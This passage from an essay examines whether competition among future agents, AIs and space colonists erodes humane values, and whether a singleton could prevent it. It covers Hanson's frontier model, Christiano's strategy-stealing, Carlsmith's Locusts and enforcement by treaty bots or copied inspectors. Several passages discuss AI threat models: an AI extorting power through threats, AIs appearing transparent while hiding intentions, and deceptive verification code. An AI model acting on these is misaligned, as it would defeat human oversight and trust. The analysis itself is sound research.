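Millidge challenged the pessimists in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, at a workshop that Kulveit helped to organize. He pointed out that intense competition is nothing new. Plankton live in much the same water and compete for the same sunlight, yet no single species has taken over the ocean. Competition often produces variety, partly because organisms have limited energy, so being good at one thing usually means being worse at another. Also, when one type becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage.

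He argued that human values themselves came from competition. Friendship helps animals that need allies, curiosity helps them learn, and anger discourages cheats. Moral ideas such as justice and honour help large groups cooperate, and groups that cooperate tend to beat groups that don't. AIs could have even better reasons to cooperate than humans do. They might remember every past dealing, inspect one another's code for signs of deceit, and share their thoughts directly without using words. If so, a multipolar world might develop something like trust and fairness without anyone imposing them.

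Millidge also did not think that relaxing the competition would necessarily help, because a population under little pressure drifts, and most directions it could drift in lead to things that nobody values. This is a fair point against the assumption that whatever competition removes must have been good.

He specified that cooperation is in agents' interest when they have roughly equal power, expect to meet again, remember who cheated, and can gain from working together. It becomes a moral rule partly because working out the best move every time takes too much effort, so "don't steal" is a useful shortcut. An AI that could easily calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it might not need the rule. Some AIs might also become far more powerful than the rest, or merge with each other. The usual reasons for treating others fairly would then no longer apply.

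People who discussed the talk online raised the more basic problem that machines might trade, keep promises and form alliances with each other without including humans, or anything conscious. Humans cooperate on a vast scale, and this has done little for most other animals. One commenter used the same comparison as Bostrom, saying that it is useful for corporations to be able to have reputations and make agreements, but that a world with only corporations in it would be lifeless.

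Others distinguished valuing a friend from finding friendship useful. A person who only finds it useful will drop the friend when it stops being so. Humans evolved real affection, perhaps because our ancestors could not calculate well enough to fake it. A sufficiently capable AI could explore without being curious and cooperate without caring about anyone, because it had worked out that doing so would serve its goals. Competition would then preserve the behaviour without the curiosity and affection that people value.

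Millidge's argument weakens the claim that competition must end in identical agents that do nothing except reproduce. Evolution has already produced creatures that love and play under fierce competition. But those creatures had to raise slow-growing children and rely on neighbours about as strong as themselves. As Hendrycks argued, such pressures might not protect humans from AIs that far surpass them.

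## Competition for space, and whether other values can keep pace

Millidge and his critics disagreed about which traits competition would preserve. It is easier to say exactly how far an agent falls behind if it cares about anything besides growth. People have studied this most for space colonization, because nearly all resources are in space and the distances make it hard for any ruler to intervene. If even a tiny handicap is enough to lose the competition for space, Bostrom's eudaemonic agents will end up with almost nothing unless a singleton protects them.

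### A frontier without a ruler

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) contains the most exact early model of such a race. Hanson credited the idea behind it to Carl Feynman, who had commented that selection might eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier. Hanson announced the paper on the Extropians list in March 1998, eight months before Leitl and Yudkowsky quarrelled there, and thanked Leitl and Metzger for comments.

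His subject was aliens. Astronomers had been guessing how advanced civilizations would behave. Sagan and Newman, for example, had argued that only peaceful ones would last long enough to colonize much of the galaxy. Hanson wanted to derive the colonists' behaviour instead. He pictured space as a desert dotted with "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which then launches seeds of its own. He assumed that:

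1. Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change over time.
2. Each colony is free to act on its own values.
3. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first.
4. The wave of colonization spreads for long enough, before it meets another, that the fastest colonists come to dominate its front.

He also gave all the colonists the same technology, which has stopped improving. He made the third assumption because seeds at the front may travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and it is hard to see how anyone could police them.

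A singleton that controlled its colonies would violate the second assumption. The model therefore can't rule out such a singleton, because it only predicts what happens where nobody is in control.

Each generation of colonists covers a distance x, from one oasis to the next, in a time T. That time includes the years a colony spends growing before it launches and the years its seeds spend in flight. The lineage therefore advances at an average speed of x/T. If a colony launches N seeds, and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip on average, then its expected number of surviving successors is

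G = N / A

A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, and seeds that fly a shorter distance are more likely to survive. Longer waits and shorter flights therefore raise G, but they also slow the lineage's spread.

Suppose that colonies double in size every 10 years, and that each launches 1,000 seeds after 100 years. The seeds fly 10 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and one in 100 survives. Each colony then has 10 successors, and the lineage covers 10 light-years every 120 years. Now suppose that a variant launches 30 years sooner, when its colonies are an eighth of the size and can launch only 125 seeds. Each colony has 1.25 successors on average, but the variant covers 10 light-years every 90 years. After 9,000 years the variant is 1,000 light-years from home and the original lineage is 750. The original has eight times as many successors per colony,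 but the variant has already taken the stars ahead of them.

The same thing can happen again whenever colonists at the front have more than one successor each. Some lineage can launch a little sooner, or fly a little farther, and still have enough survivors to keep going. It then pulls ahead and becomes the new front. So the front is stable only when the colonists there do the following:

maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

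The need for survivors normally limits the speed, so G is exactly 1. In the example, this happens when each colony launches 100 seeds after about 67 years and one survives. Hanson's first result is that G stays at 1 however productive the colonies are. If a colony at the front launches a million seeds, on average all but one die on the way, which cancels the enormous growth at the oases.

Sturdy seeds are far more valuable than plain ones under these conditions. If the danger per light-year is constant and a plain seed has a one in a trillion chance of arriving, a seed that is half as likely to be destroyed in each short stretch has a one in a million chance, because halving the danger changes the chance of arrival to its square root. Colonists at the front would therefore spend as many resources on a million of the sturdier seeds as on a trillion plain ones. They have nothing to spare for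 art or leisure, because they can use any resources they save to expand faster.

Most colonists fall behind the front through bad luck. Any who have kept their ancestors' preferences try to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks standing. He thought this might explain why we see no aliens, because a wave of colonists could have passed long ago and missed our solar system. When Leitl asked where the artefacts were, Hanson answered that the colonists might not have stayed long enough to build any that we could see.

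Wei Dai raised a point closer to the dispute about singletons. He suggested that if the colonies in a region cooperate, they need to hurry only at its borders and might leave the interior more or less alone. Hanson doubted the interior would stay untouched for very long, though he said someone would have to work out a model. He also admitted in the paper that he had not properly considered coordination among colonies far behind the front, or slower waves of colonists who want different things. A second wave at 79% of the speed of the first would still reach about half the volume that the first does, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49, and it could live on whatever the first wave had no time to use.

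### The colonists who stay behind

Hanson returned to the subject ten years later in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, which describes what life might be like a million years from now. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. He expected life at the frontier to be as hard as that of most wild animals, or of most people in history who lived at subsistence level. But he thought the colonists could find value and happiness in their lives, which makes his forecast gentler than Bostrom's.

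According to the essay, the evolutionary analysis works only if personalities are stable enough from one generation to the next, they vary enough, and the race lasts for enough generations. Stability and variety correspond to two of Lewontin's conditions, and the race supplies the third, differences in fitness.

But Hanson also found a large gap in the argument for selection. A lineage can stay competitive at the front even if its members far behind occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to something else. Suppose a launch leaves some of a colony's capital unused, and a few colonists stay behind who no longer compete to reach the front. They can develop the oasis and then settle any deserted ones nearby. Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders with far fewer resources than an invasion takes, so later arrivals can't profitably displace these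 colonists.

The character of the settled regions then depends on which kinds of colonists the front left behind. Selection at the front only weakly disfavours leaving colonists behind, so Hanson thought that the habits of those who stayed might be "somewhat arbitrary". Most of the colonized universe will eventually be far behind the front, so the values of the fastest colonists might be a poor guide to most of it. The model's harshest predictions therefore apply only to a thin shell, though this doesn't guarantee that the settlers behind it will be happy or kind.

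### Locusts and Eudaimonians

In a September 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could race just as hard until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start spending resources on welfare.

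To do this, their probes have to carry an extra instruction about what to do at the end. Shulman reasoned that any self-copying probe needs an AI, astronomical records and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in total (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction, which could be as simple as an order to obey messages sent after the probe, might increase this by one part in a billion. Memory would be a small part of the probe's mass compared with its engines, shielding and factories, so he guessed that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion.

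By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillionth of that distance behind them, which is 0.01 light-years, or about 20 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. Meteorites, or variations in the distance between stars, would make a much bigger difference.

The expansion of space ends the race before this lead can grow large enough to decide it. Beyond a certain distance, galaxies recede too fast for a probe ever to catch them, and Shulman put that limit at a few billion light-years. In an infinite universe full of unclaimed stars, the lead would eventually be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same penalty would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround them.

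Compounding the advantage over generations leads to the same answer. If probes hop a million light-years at a time, they cover ten billion light-years in 10,000 generations. Over that many generations, an advantage of one part in a trillion per generation multiplies the odds by about 1.00000001. Doubling the odds would take about 700 billion generations.

The end of the race also removes the reason to waste resources. Locusts that had fallen behind might take apart a whole solar system for a one in ten trillion chance of getting back to the front. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to make similar sacrifices early on, when doing so noticeably increased their speed, because they would gain more resources than they used up. As the reachable universe filled up, extra speed would gain them less and less, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies.

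Hanson replied in the comments that this could work if the Eudaimonians controlled a large fraction of the frontier at the start and first competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he thought it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another comment pointed out that programming self-control into a probe differs from finding a human with that much patience. This seems right about the probes, but the people who build them must still agree on the instruction and get it right before launch. The probes must also copy it accurately, which digital error correction makes much easier for them than for animals.

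Hanson made a related point in *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people who are content to pursue their current values must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this because they compete until there is nothing left to win.

Other readers doubted that anyone would fund such probes, since the happy lives would be billions of years away and would bring the sponsor no benefit. The Locusts have a similar problem. Launching the first seeds would take a huge effort, and one reply pointed out that filling the universe with things that merely spread isn't a very exciting cause.

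### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's argument doesn't depend on space travel. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a general version of it in 2013, which *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes at length. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and keep rivals from taking over, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. On this view, evolution does not favour self-interest as such.

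History seems to show otherwise, and Christiano thought there were two reasons. Animals mostly don't plan far ahead, so an animal that gathers resources is usually one that likes gathering them. And parents can't copy their values into their children, so even a person with a thousand-year plan has to leave it to people who may not share it. Machines that plan well and build successors with the same goals would have neither limitation. He concluded that selection among them would favour patience, because those that care most about the far future would put the most into shaping it.

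In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano made the idea more precise and applied it to AI. Suppose that an AI with its own goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, and each can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each of the 100 parties should expect to end up with 1%, so the humans together should expect to keep their 99%. The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much influence. That influence must also be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to use it for.

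The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. In Christiano's version, stealing a strategy likewise means copying what a rival does and keeping the resulting gains.

If everyone could do this perfectly, selection would have no effect on final goals. In the Price equation, the covariance between agents' final goals and their number of successors would be zero. Selection would favour good planners over bad ones, but it would not favour a good planner that wants paperclips over an equally good one that wants happy people. Bostrom's value erosion would then stop once the agents were capable enough. The evolutionary objection would also be somewhat weaker, because a ruling agency would not grow more slowly than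 its rivals just because it cared about something besides growth.

Christiano considered the assumption only approximately true but still useful, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that people may not know how to give an AI the goals they intend. If every highly capable AI ends up pursuing paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Threats are another exception. An agent with 1% of the world's power might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the majority can't copy that strategy if they would hate to carry out the threat.

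People also want things besides influence over the distant future. If an AI with 1% of all resources devotes all of its share to the long term, and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI provides about 9% of the total long-term investment. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that wouldn't compound. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could lose us much of the universe's potential value.

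Wei Dai's more basic objection was that an AI that respects its users' wishes may have to respect their mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that users could ask the AI to acquire influence for them to use later and let it work out how. That deals with subtle strategies, but it requires people to trust a plan they can't understand, which again depends on having given the AI the right goals.

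Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, found the argument plausible but drew a much less hopeful conclusion. He accepted that altruists who plan far ahead could survive, but thought they would probably remain a minority because companies, governments and rich individuals also plan strategically. He also doubted that caring about the next million years gives anyone much advantage over a clever but short-sighted rival. He added that wealthy egoists will invest in advanced AI too, and that an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has good reason to be patient.

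Like Millidge's critics, Tomasik expected the powerful to go on cooperating but was unsure whether compassion for those with nothing to offer in return would survive. In many people such compassion comes from emotions that don't help them compete, and those emotions might disappear. Values also drift without much selection. His starting guess was that the future balance of altruists and egoists would be roughly the same as among powerful people today, because he distrusted theoretical arguments for dramatic changes.

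His guess is a sensible check on Christiano's optimism, but the strategy-stealing argument implies at most that altruists can keep the share they start with, not that they will gain more. If their share is small when advanced AI arrives, it will stay small even if they copy others' strategies perfectly.

### Values that cannot keep up

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up these exceptions in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He began by separating work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't need to be good at fighting. Likewise, he thought biological humans would eventually have no hope of competing for almost any kind of job, but that AIs might still do the work on behalf of human values. The harder problem is whether the values themselves would be a handicap, even if people knew exactly how to give them to an AI.

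Carlsmith complained that discussions of competition, including Alexander's essay on Moloch, tend to conflate two problems with different solutions. In a coordination problem such as an arms race, all sides gain if they can make a deal and stick to it. Two civilizations that both want to use the galaxies for something have this reason to agree on a slower race. But a Locust doesn't, because burning resources to go faster is its goal, so better communication or more trust would not help.

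He imagined Locusts that burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. This differs greatly from Shulman's picture, and simple geometry shows how much depends on the size of the speed penalty. Suppose two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Ignoring the expansion of space, the slower civilization gets a sphere whose diameter is roughly the starting distance divided by the penalty. With a 1% penalty, that sphere is about 1,000 light-years across, a small part of one galaxy, and the Locusts take everything else. With a penalty of one in a trillion, the sphere is ten trillion light-years across. If the reachable universe is ten billion light-years in radius, the two sides then get almost equal shares of it. With a penalty of one in two billion, the slower side still gets nearly a third.

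The Eudaimonians could match the Locusts by burning galaxies too, but they would have less left to enjoy. If each hop covers 1% of the distance to the edge of the reachable universe, the last hop contains only about 3% of the total volume. Eudaimonians who burned everything before the last hop would keep their share of the frontier but lose most of what they were racing for. Shulman expected them to stop burning well before then. Nobody knows enough about the engineering to say how early they could safely stop, because that depends on how much speed burning adds.

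Moral rules could also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or exploit others cannot copy a strategy that requires these things, even if it would gain a great deal. Carlsmith mentioned several other handicaps. Good agents may have to protect fragile human bodies, or use resources to keep their own values from drifting, while their rivals do neither. People may be easier to persuade of some values than of others. Agents that don't stop to think may get ahead of those that do, even while making mistakes by their own standards.

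*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* similarly argues that some values are more conducive to expansion into space, so we should expect them to be more common among the civilizations that expand most. A civilization that worries about spreading suffering may want to study the risks before it launches anything, while one that sees no danger can leave at once. Christiano was right that a delay of a few decades hardly matters to humanity's total resources, since astronomical events take so long, but if there is a rival, the delay could determine who gets those resources. If the rival is 10 light-years away and its probes travel at nearly the speed of light, a delay of just over 10 years lets it reach every star first, including those closest to the cautious civilization.

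Shulman's probes could avoid the delay by leaving immediately and waiting for instructions. That is a good solution if the danger lies in deciding what to do with the stars, but it doesn't help if the cautious civilization is afraid of the probes themselves.

Carlsmith conceded that he was cheating a little, because he could imagine whichever opponent does best against good values, and real competition may never produce one as extreme as a Locust. But he also thought that competition would gradually push agents in that direction. An agent that starts to value power for its own sake, instead of as a means, may become slightly more competitive. Christiano would presumably reply that a good planner seeks just as much power either way. The drift therefore matters most among agents that plan badly or have other commitments.

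Carlsmith's remedy was to stop anyone from creating Locusts, or at least to keep Locusts from growing strong. He thought the best futures would need a good deal of this control, which frightened him because whoever enforced it would need to watch over reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space. He compared it to Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. He was also unsure how bad a world of Locusts would be. Locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to win, and if any sufficiently reflective mind is conscious, their world might be full of consciousness. Still, he considered the worst possibilities likely enough that nobody should leave competition unchecked.

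### Attack and defence between the stars

All these calculations depend on the assumption that whoever reaches a star first can keep it. If invaders could take it later, the Eudaimonians would have to spend their resources on weapons instead of welfare, and the Locusts would have no reason to stop when the last star was taken.

The usual argument that defenders have the advantage in space is based on distance. An essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invasion ship has to slow down when it arrives. The attackers can use equipment at home to launch it, but they can't count on having any at the destination, so the ship has to carry its own fuel for braking. If landing one tonne takes 19 tonnes of fuel, the attackers have to bring 20 tonnes up to full speed, and the tonne that lands will face a defender with the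 resources of an entire solar system.

Weapons that don't need to stop are more dangerous. A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the attack. But it can't change course, as 80,000 Hours explained in a 2026 podcast episode on intergalactic war. Someone firing at the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changes its orbit even slightly could by then be anywhere in an enormous volume.

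Hanson had made a similar distinction in 2008. He expected that long-distance weapons could destroy an oasis but not capture it. That gives some protection against Locusts who want the resources, since a ruined solar system is of little use to them, but much less against an enemy who would rather ruin the system than let anyone else have it, or who can gain by threatening to ruin it.

One person who discussed Carlsmith's talk online put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and therefore estimated that leaving the Locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. They reasoned that whoever arrives first can hold a place with a small fraction of its resources unless an attacker uses far more. This is a guess about technology that nobody has built. The same person also raised a serious counterargument, that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge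 attacks, in which case safety would mean settling for something less efficient.

The same discussion raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything it reaches. The commenter thought it perhaps 40% likely that someone could trigger this deliberately. No colony could defend itself, however well armed, so a single reckless group anywhere might end the competition for everyone.

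A defensive advantage would help good values survive in a multipolar world, but it would make a singleton's colonies harder to control. A colony that can hold off the Locusts can probably also hold off the government that sent it. If a ruling power allowed Locusts to settle a distant galaxy, it might never be able to remove them, or to stop a colony that started to torture its inhabitants.

Hanson thought the crucial period would begin when competitive colonization first became possible. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun colonists who break the rules. Once that growth slows, he thought, the leaders at the frontier can no longer be caught, and threats and rewards from home will have little effect on them. A singleton that wanted to keep control would therefore have to bind its colonists before they left, and Hanson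 had already discussed the commitments and policing this would require in 2000.

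## The reply from coordination

Selection may favour whoever copies fastest, but intelligent agents such as people, uploads and AIs can notice this and agree on rules to limit growth, which bacteria in a flask can't do. If they foresee a contest that will destroy everything they value, they have good reason to stop it before it starts.

The rules need enforcement, though. If the parties to an agreement can detect and defeat anyone who breaks it, including any group of their own members, the agreement is itself a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Even an authority whose only job was to stop others from dominating would qualify. In an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one participant described a monopolies commission and conceded that it would itself be a singleton if it could overcome any local challenge.

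International bodies are nowhere near this today. Assadi cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it concludes that they are trying to build weapons. He writes that if such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government.

On this view, the threat of selection is itself a reason to expect a singleton. But the agents have to reach their agreement in time and then keep it.

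### Why a local power would not be enough

Bostrom considered two ways for a society to protect its eudaemonic agents. It could prevent any other kind from arising, or it could change the conditions so that the eudaemonic kind stayed fit.

He rejected prevention as the main policy. Careful checking might eliminate random copying errors, but minds also change when they learn, mature, add new abilities or combine parts from different sources, and nobody could foresee all the results. Preventing every dangerous change might require a completely static society, which he thought undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could and happily give up leisure to do it, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

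The remaining option was to change which agents are fit. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental functions, but this would be expensive if outsourcing was the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing would continue where it brought the greatest returns. The government would need to act only against those agents without worthwhile experiences that threatened to take over the eudaemonic agents' niches. He argued that this would not amount to "helping the weak and unfit", because a society's laws and institutions already help to determine who is fit.

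For example, suppose that eudaemonic agents own half the wealth in a country and increase it by 2% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. If the government taxes about half a per cent of the others' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both halves grow by 2.5%, so their shares stay the same and internal selection for wealth stops.

Now suppose that a neighbouring country has no eudaemonic agents and no such tax, so its whole economy grows by 3% a year. If the two countries start out equal, the neighbour is ten times as rich after about 470 years. This is Bostrom's argument that only a singleton could control evolution. A local power can change which of its inhabitants are fit, but unless its policy happens to maximize productivity, the power becomes less fit than its rivals. Selection then acts among powers instead of among agents.

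It might not take centuries, either. In the example, the neighbour's economy doubles about 20 times in 470 years. If uploads made that economy double every month, with the same proportional gap in growth, 20 doublings would take less than two years. Bostrom also expected powers to react before they fell behind. A government that knows its policy will eventually ruin it may abandon the policy at once, so the effects of selection could appear before any selection takes place.

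A singleton doesn't have this problem because no neighbour can overtake it. It could bear the half a per cent forever, and could let its inhabitants experiment, since it would keep the power to intervene if an experiment went badly.

The argument shows that control over evolution is unstable when rivals can turn greater wealth into conquest or influence, but it doesn't quite show that only a singleton could make it stable. A country that could easily defend its borders against a much richer neighbour could keep its tax, and a patient one might postpone its subsidies until the race was over, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. A singleton is the remedy that works even if attack is easy and few countries are patient.

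### Permanent alliances

Bostrom also considered what would happen if nobody created a singleton in advance and the competitors went to war. He thought some eudaemonic agents might survive, even though the less efficient of two species competing for the same niche usually dies out. He saw no reason why all the eudaemonic agents should end up on the same side. Each coalition would need members, and the coalitions might bid against each other for agents who had not yet chosen, so some eudaemonic agents could get good terms from the side that eventually won.

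In human politics, the winners could break these terms after the victory. Bostrom suggested that advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently by letting others scan their minds and by using technology to control motivation. If no member of the winning coalition could ever change sides, the eudaemonic members would be permanently safe. The coalition would then be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom thought it would be much better to create one directly than to fight a war first, especially since the war might kill everyone.

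The terms would depend on when the parties bargained. Eudaemonic agents would be valuable allies while they owned half the world, but after falling behind for a long time they would have little to offer, and a coalition could win without them. A permanent commitment would preserve whatever bargain the parties struck, even a bad one.

### The exchange of October 2000

Members of the Extropians list were already disputing permanent commitment before Bostrom circulated his draft. In October 2000, Leitl described "seeds" weighing far less than 100 kilograms that would ride microwave beams at close to the speed of light and copy themselves within days or weeks of landing. He suggested a wave of them would leave no survivors. Samantha Atkins asked why everyone assumed that technologically capable species would develop "zero compassion along the way". She thought such species could, with enough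 time and intelligence, find "better games to play than simplistic Darwinian ones".

Finney thought an intelligent being was unlikely to launch a mindless wave on purpose, because nobody would benefit. He thought ordinary colonization was more likely to turn gradually into a race, as the colonies that cared most about speed came to dominate. But if the founders could foresee this, they could "lock in" certain principles in their daughter colonies to prevent it. Evolution needs variation, and while DNA has arguably evolved to vary in useful ways, engineers can choose designs that prevent variation. Finney admitted that any engineered system will break eventually, but he thought the constraints could plausibly last much longer than the expected history of the universe.

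Hanson answered both. He wrote that the outcome depended on the "ability to coordinate and commit", not on resources, intelligence, foresight or compassion. He compared the colonists to companies that want to raise prices together. All gain if they all keep to the high price, but each gains even more by secretly selling extra goods for slightly less. The companies are clever and rich and understand the situation, yet such cartels typically fail to keep prices near the level they want.

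Hanson conceded that a single colonizing agency might assign property rights in space and take its time. But he worried about "sooners", named after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the land was legally open. If some colonists left early and got ahead of the official ones, the agency might be unable to stop or punish them, because they would have moved on by the time the police arrived. The agency would need a way to project force farther and faster than colonists can spread, which he found hard to imagine.

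If the sooners leave ten years early at half the speed of light, they are five light-years ahead when the police set out. Police travelling at 60% of the speed of light catch them after 50 years, 30 light-years from home. At 51%, the chase takes 500 years and covers 255 light-years, and the sooners may have founded several generations of colonies by then. In Hanson's model the colonists at the front already travel as fast as they can sustain, so the police would have little or no advantage in speed. Hanson had told Wei Dai in March 1998 that the resources needed to catch sooners would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

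Dai had suggested that law-abiding colonists could attack the descendants of violators wherever they met them. Hanson replied that the colonists would have to treat every probe as an outlaw unless it could prove its ancestry, and that sooners who stayed ahead might not care. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, doubted in 2000 that anyone would gain from building a colony only to leave again, since curious travellers would want to stop and look around. Even if most travellers stop, the few who don't will be the ones who reach the front.

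Atkins proposed a better answer, which was to post intelligent guards throughout the protected region beforehand, strong enough to deter anyone who might break the agreement. Leitl had objected that the speed of light prevents coordinated action over such distances, but Atkins pointed out that local guards don't need to coordinate. This works where the guards have already arrived, but to protect the rest, the power that posts them has to expand at least as fast as the sooners. Leitl thought this defeated the purpose: "if you're powerful enough to protect you're indistinguishable from the enemy". He added that Atkins had reinvented Yudkowsky's "sysop", a superintelligence that would run the world much as a system operator runs a computer.

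This objection should worry anyone who lives near such a power, but it doesn't show that a singleton is impossible, because a power that has filled space with loyal guards is itself a singleton. Finney and Hanson also disagreed less than it might appear. Finney started with one agency that builds all the colonies. Hanson granted that such an agency could hold back, but denied that several independent parties could do the same, or that anybody could restore order after the race had begun. If both were right, a singleton that doesn't form before large-scale colonization may never form.

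Hanson had also told Dai that, if enforcement works, behaviour depends on what the colonists value, and he wasn't sure how to predict that.

Bostrom's later answer, in a footnote to the 2004 paper, is close to Finney's. A singleton could give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including one that required them to give their own offspring the same desire, so it would not need police to pursue them. As technology improved, that law would also require stricter checks on new colonizers, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone colonization until it had the technology to do this.

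This deals only with sooners from the singleton's own colonies, but a singleton that controlled every launch site would face no others except aliens. The plan relies on copying loyalty very faithfully, which gets harder as the number of colonies grows. If the number of colonies doubles each generation while each colony's chance of defecting halves, the expected number of defections per generation stays the same.

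### Making commitments that hold

A singleton that starts as one agency can design loyal colonizers, but independent powers that want to create a singleton by agreement have to trust each other first. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, illustrates the difficulty with two countries that agree the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country, now even stronger, might then demand the rest. If the weaker one expects this, it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Businesses avoid this problem because courts enforce their contracts, but no court can enforce agreements between sovereign states.

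As one remedy, Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums of money, which they lose if they break the treaty. Assadi notes that peace treaties could work the same way. Deposits make sense when cheating brings a limited gain, but none would deter a country that expected cheating to give it control of the world, including control of whoever holds the deposit.

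Machines might be able to make stronger promises. An AI could change its own program so that it had to keep an agreement, then show the others its source code as proof. In a very simple case, two programs share the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise don't". Each checks the other's code, finds a match and cooperates. Changing either program so that it cheats would end the match, and with it the other's cooperation. Assadi quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 view that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. If that is right, a multipolar world of superintelligences could turn into a singleton quite easily, and competition would have little time to do damage.

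Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement without further orders from either side. Each side would have to make sure that the other hadn't hidden anything in the design, and a programming competition suggests that this could be hard.

The annual Underhanded C Contest asks for programs that look innocent to experts who read the code but secretly do something malicious. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) helped set the 2015 problem, and its *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* announced Linus Åkesson as the winner. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads under inspection. To protect military secrets, the inspectors don't see the detector's measurements. Instead, a program compares them with those from a known warhead and outputs only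 "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a program that behaved correctly in tests but later accepted fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. According to Assadi, the winning program changed how many bytes of data it compared, which let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead.

This was a contest with no real inspectors, and the winner was the best of many attempts at deception. Assadi also reports that the researcher Lennart Heim said the trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows formal proofs about what a program does, though people could still misinterpret what they had proved. Even so, the program was short, and its author wrote it in a language designed for people to read.

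Neural networks are far harder to inspect, because nobody writes the numbers inside them by hand. In about 2023, Assadi doubted that such AIs would find their own "code" much more transparent or easier to modify than we find our brains. Two AIs could exchange every number they contain and still not know whether either would keep a promise. He allows that advanced AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent so that others would trust them. They would have a strong incentive to do so, but also an incentive to appear transparent while hiding something, and he thinks it is too early to be confident which will be easier.

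### Shulman's superorganisms

Copying offers a way to trust a mind without understanding how it works. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition among uploads would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Suppose an upload works best in the first hour after a good night's sleep. Its owner could save its state at that moment, then start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it when the job is done. Shulman thought this could multiply productivity several times. An upload that wanted to survive as an individual would try to escape deletion, but one that regarded another copy's survival as its own, or cared more about the shared cause, would accept it. Some people already hold such views. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted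 or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the original body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Once competition had driven wages down to the cost of running an upload, even a modest gain in productivity would let uploads that accepted deletion outbid the others for computers.

The same method could produce officials with stable loyalties. A government could test one saved mind exhaustively, by putting it in staged situations and examining its software, then make a billion copies to serve as police, soldiers and civil servants. A fresh copy of the tested mind would replace each copy after a short period of work, so its loyalties would not have time to drift.

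Shulman applied this to treaties between rivals. If two countries, each with its own lineage of trusted copies, wanted to ban a dangerous technology, they could send joint inspection teams everywhere, with copies from both lineages on every team. An open-source program would protect the inspectors from tampering, and every member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages to the outside would be short and public, leaving little room for codes. Both countries could also regularly restore the inspectors to their saved states, so that they forgot any military secrets they had seen. The inspected country would then have much less to fear from letting them in. Shulman thought the arrangement could grow into a singleton if more countries joined.

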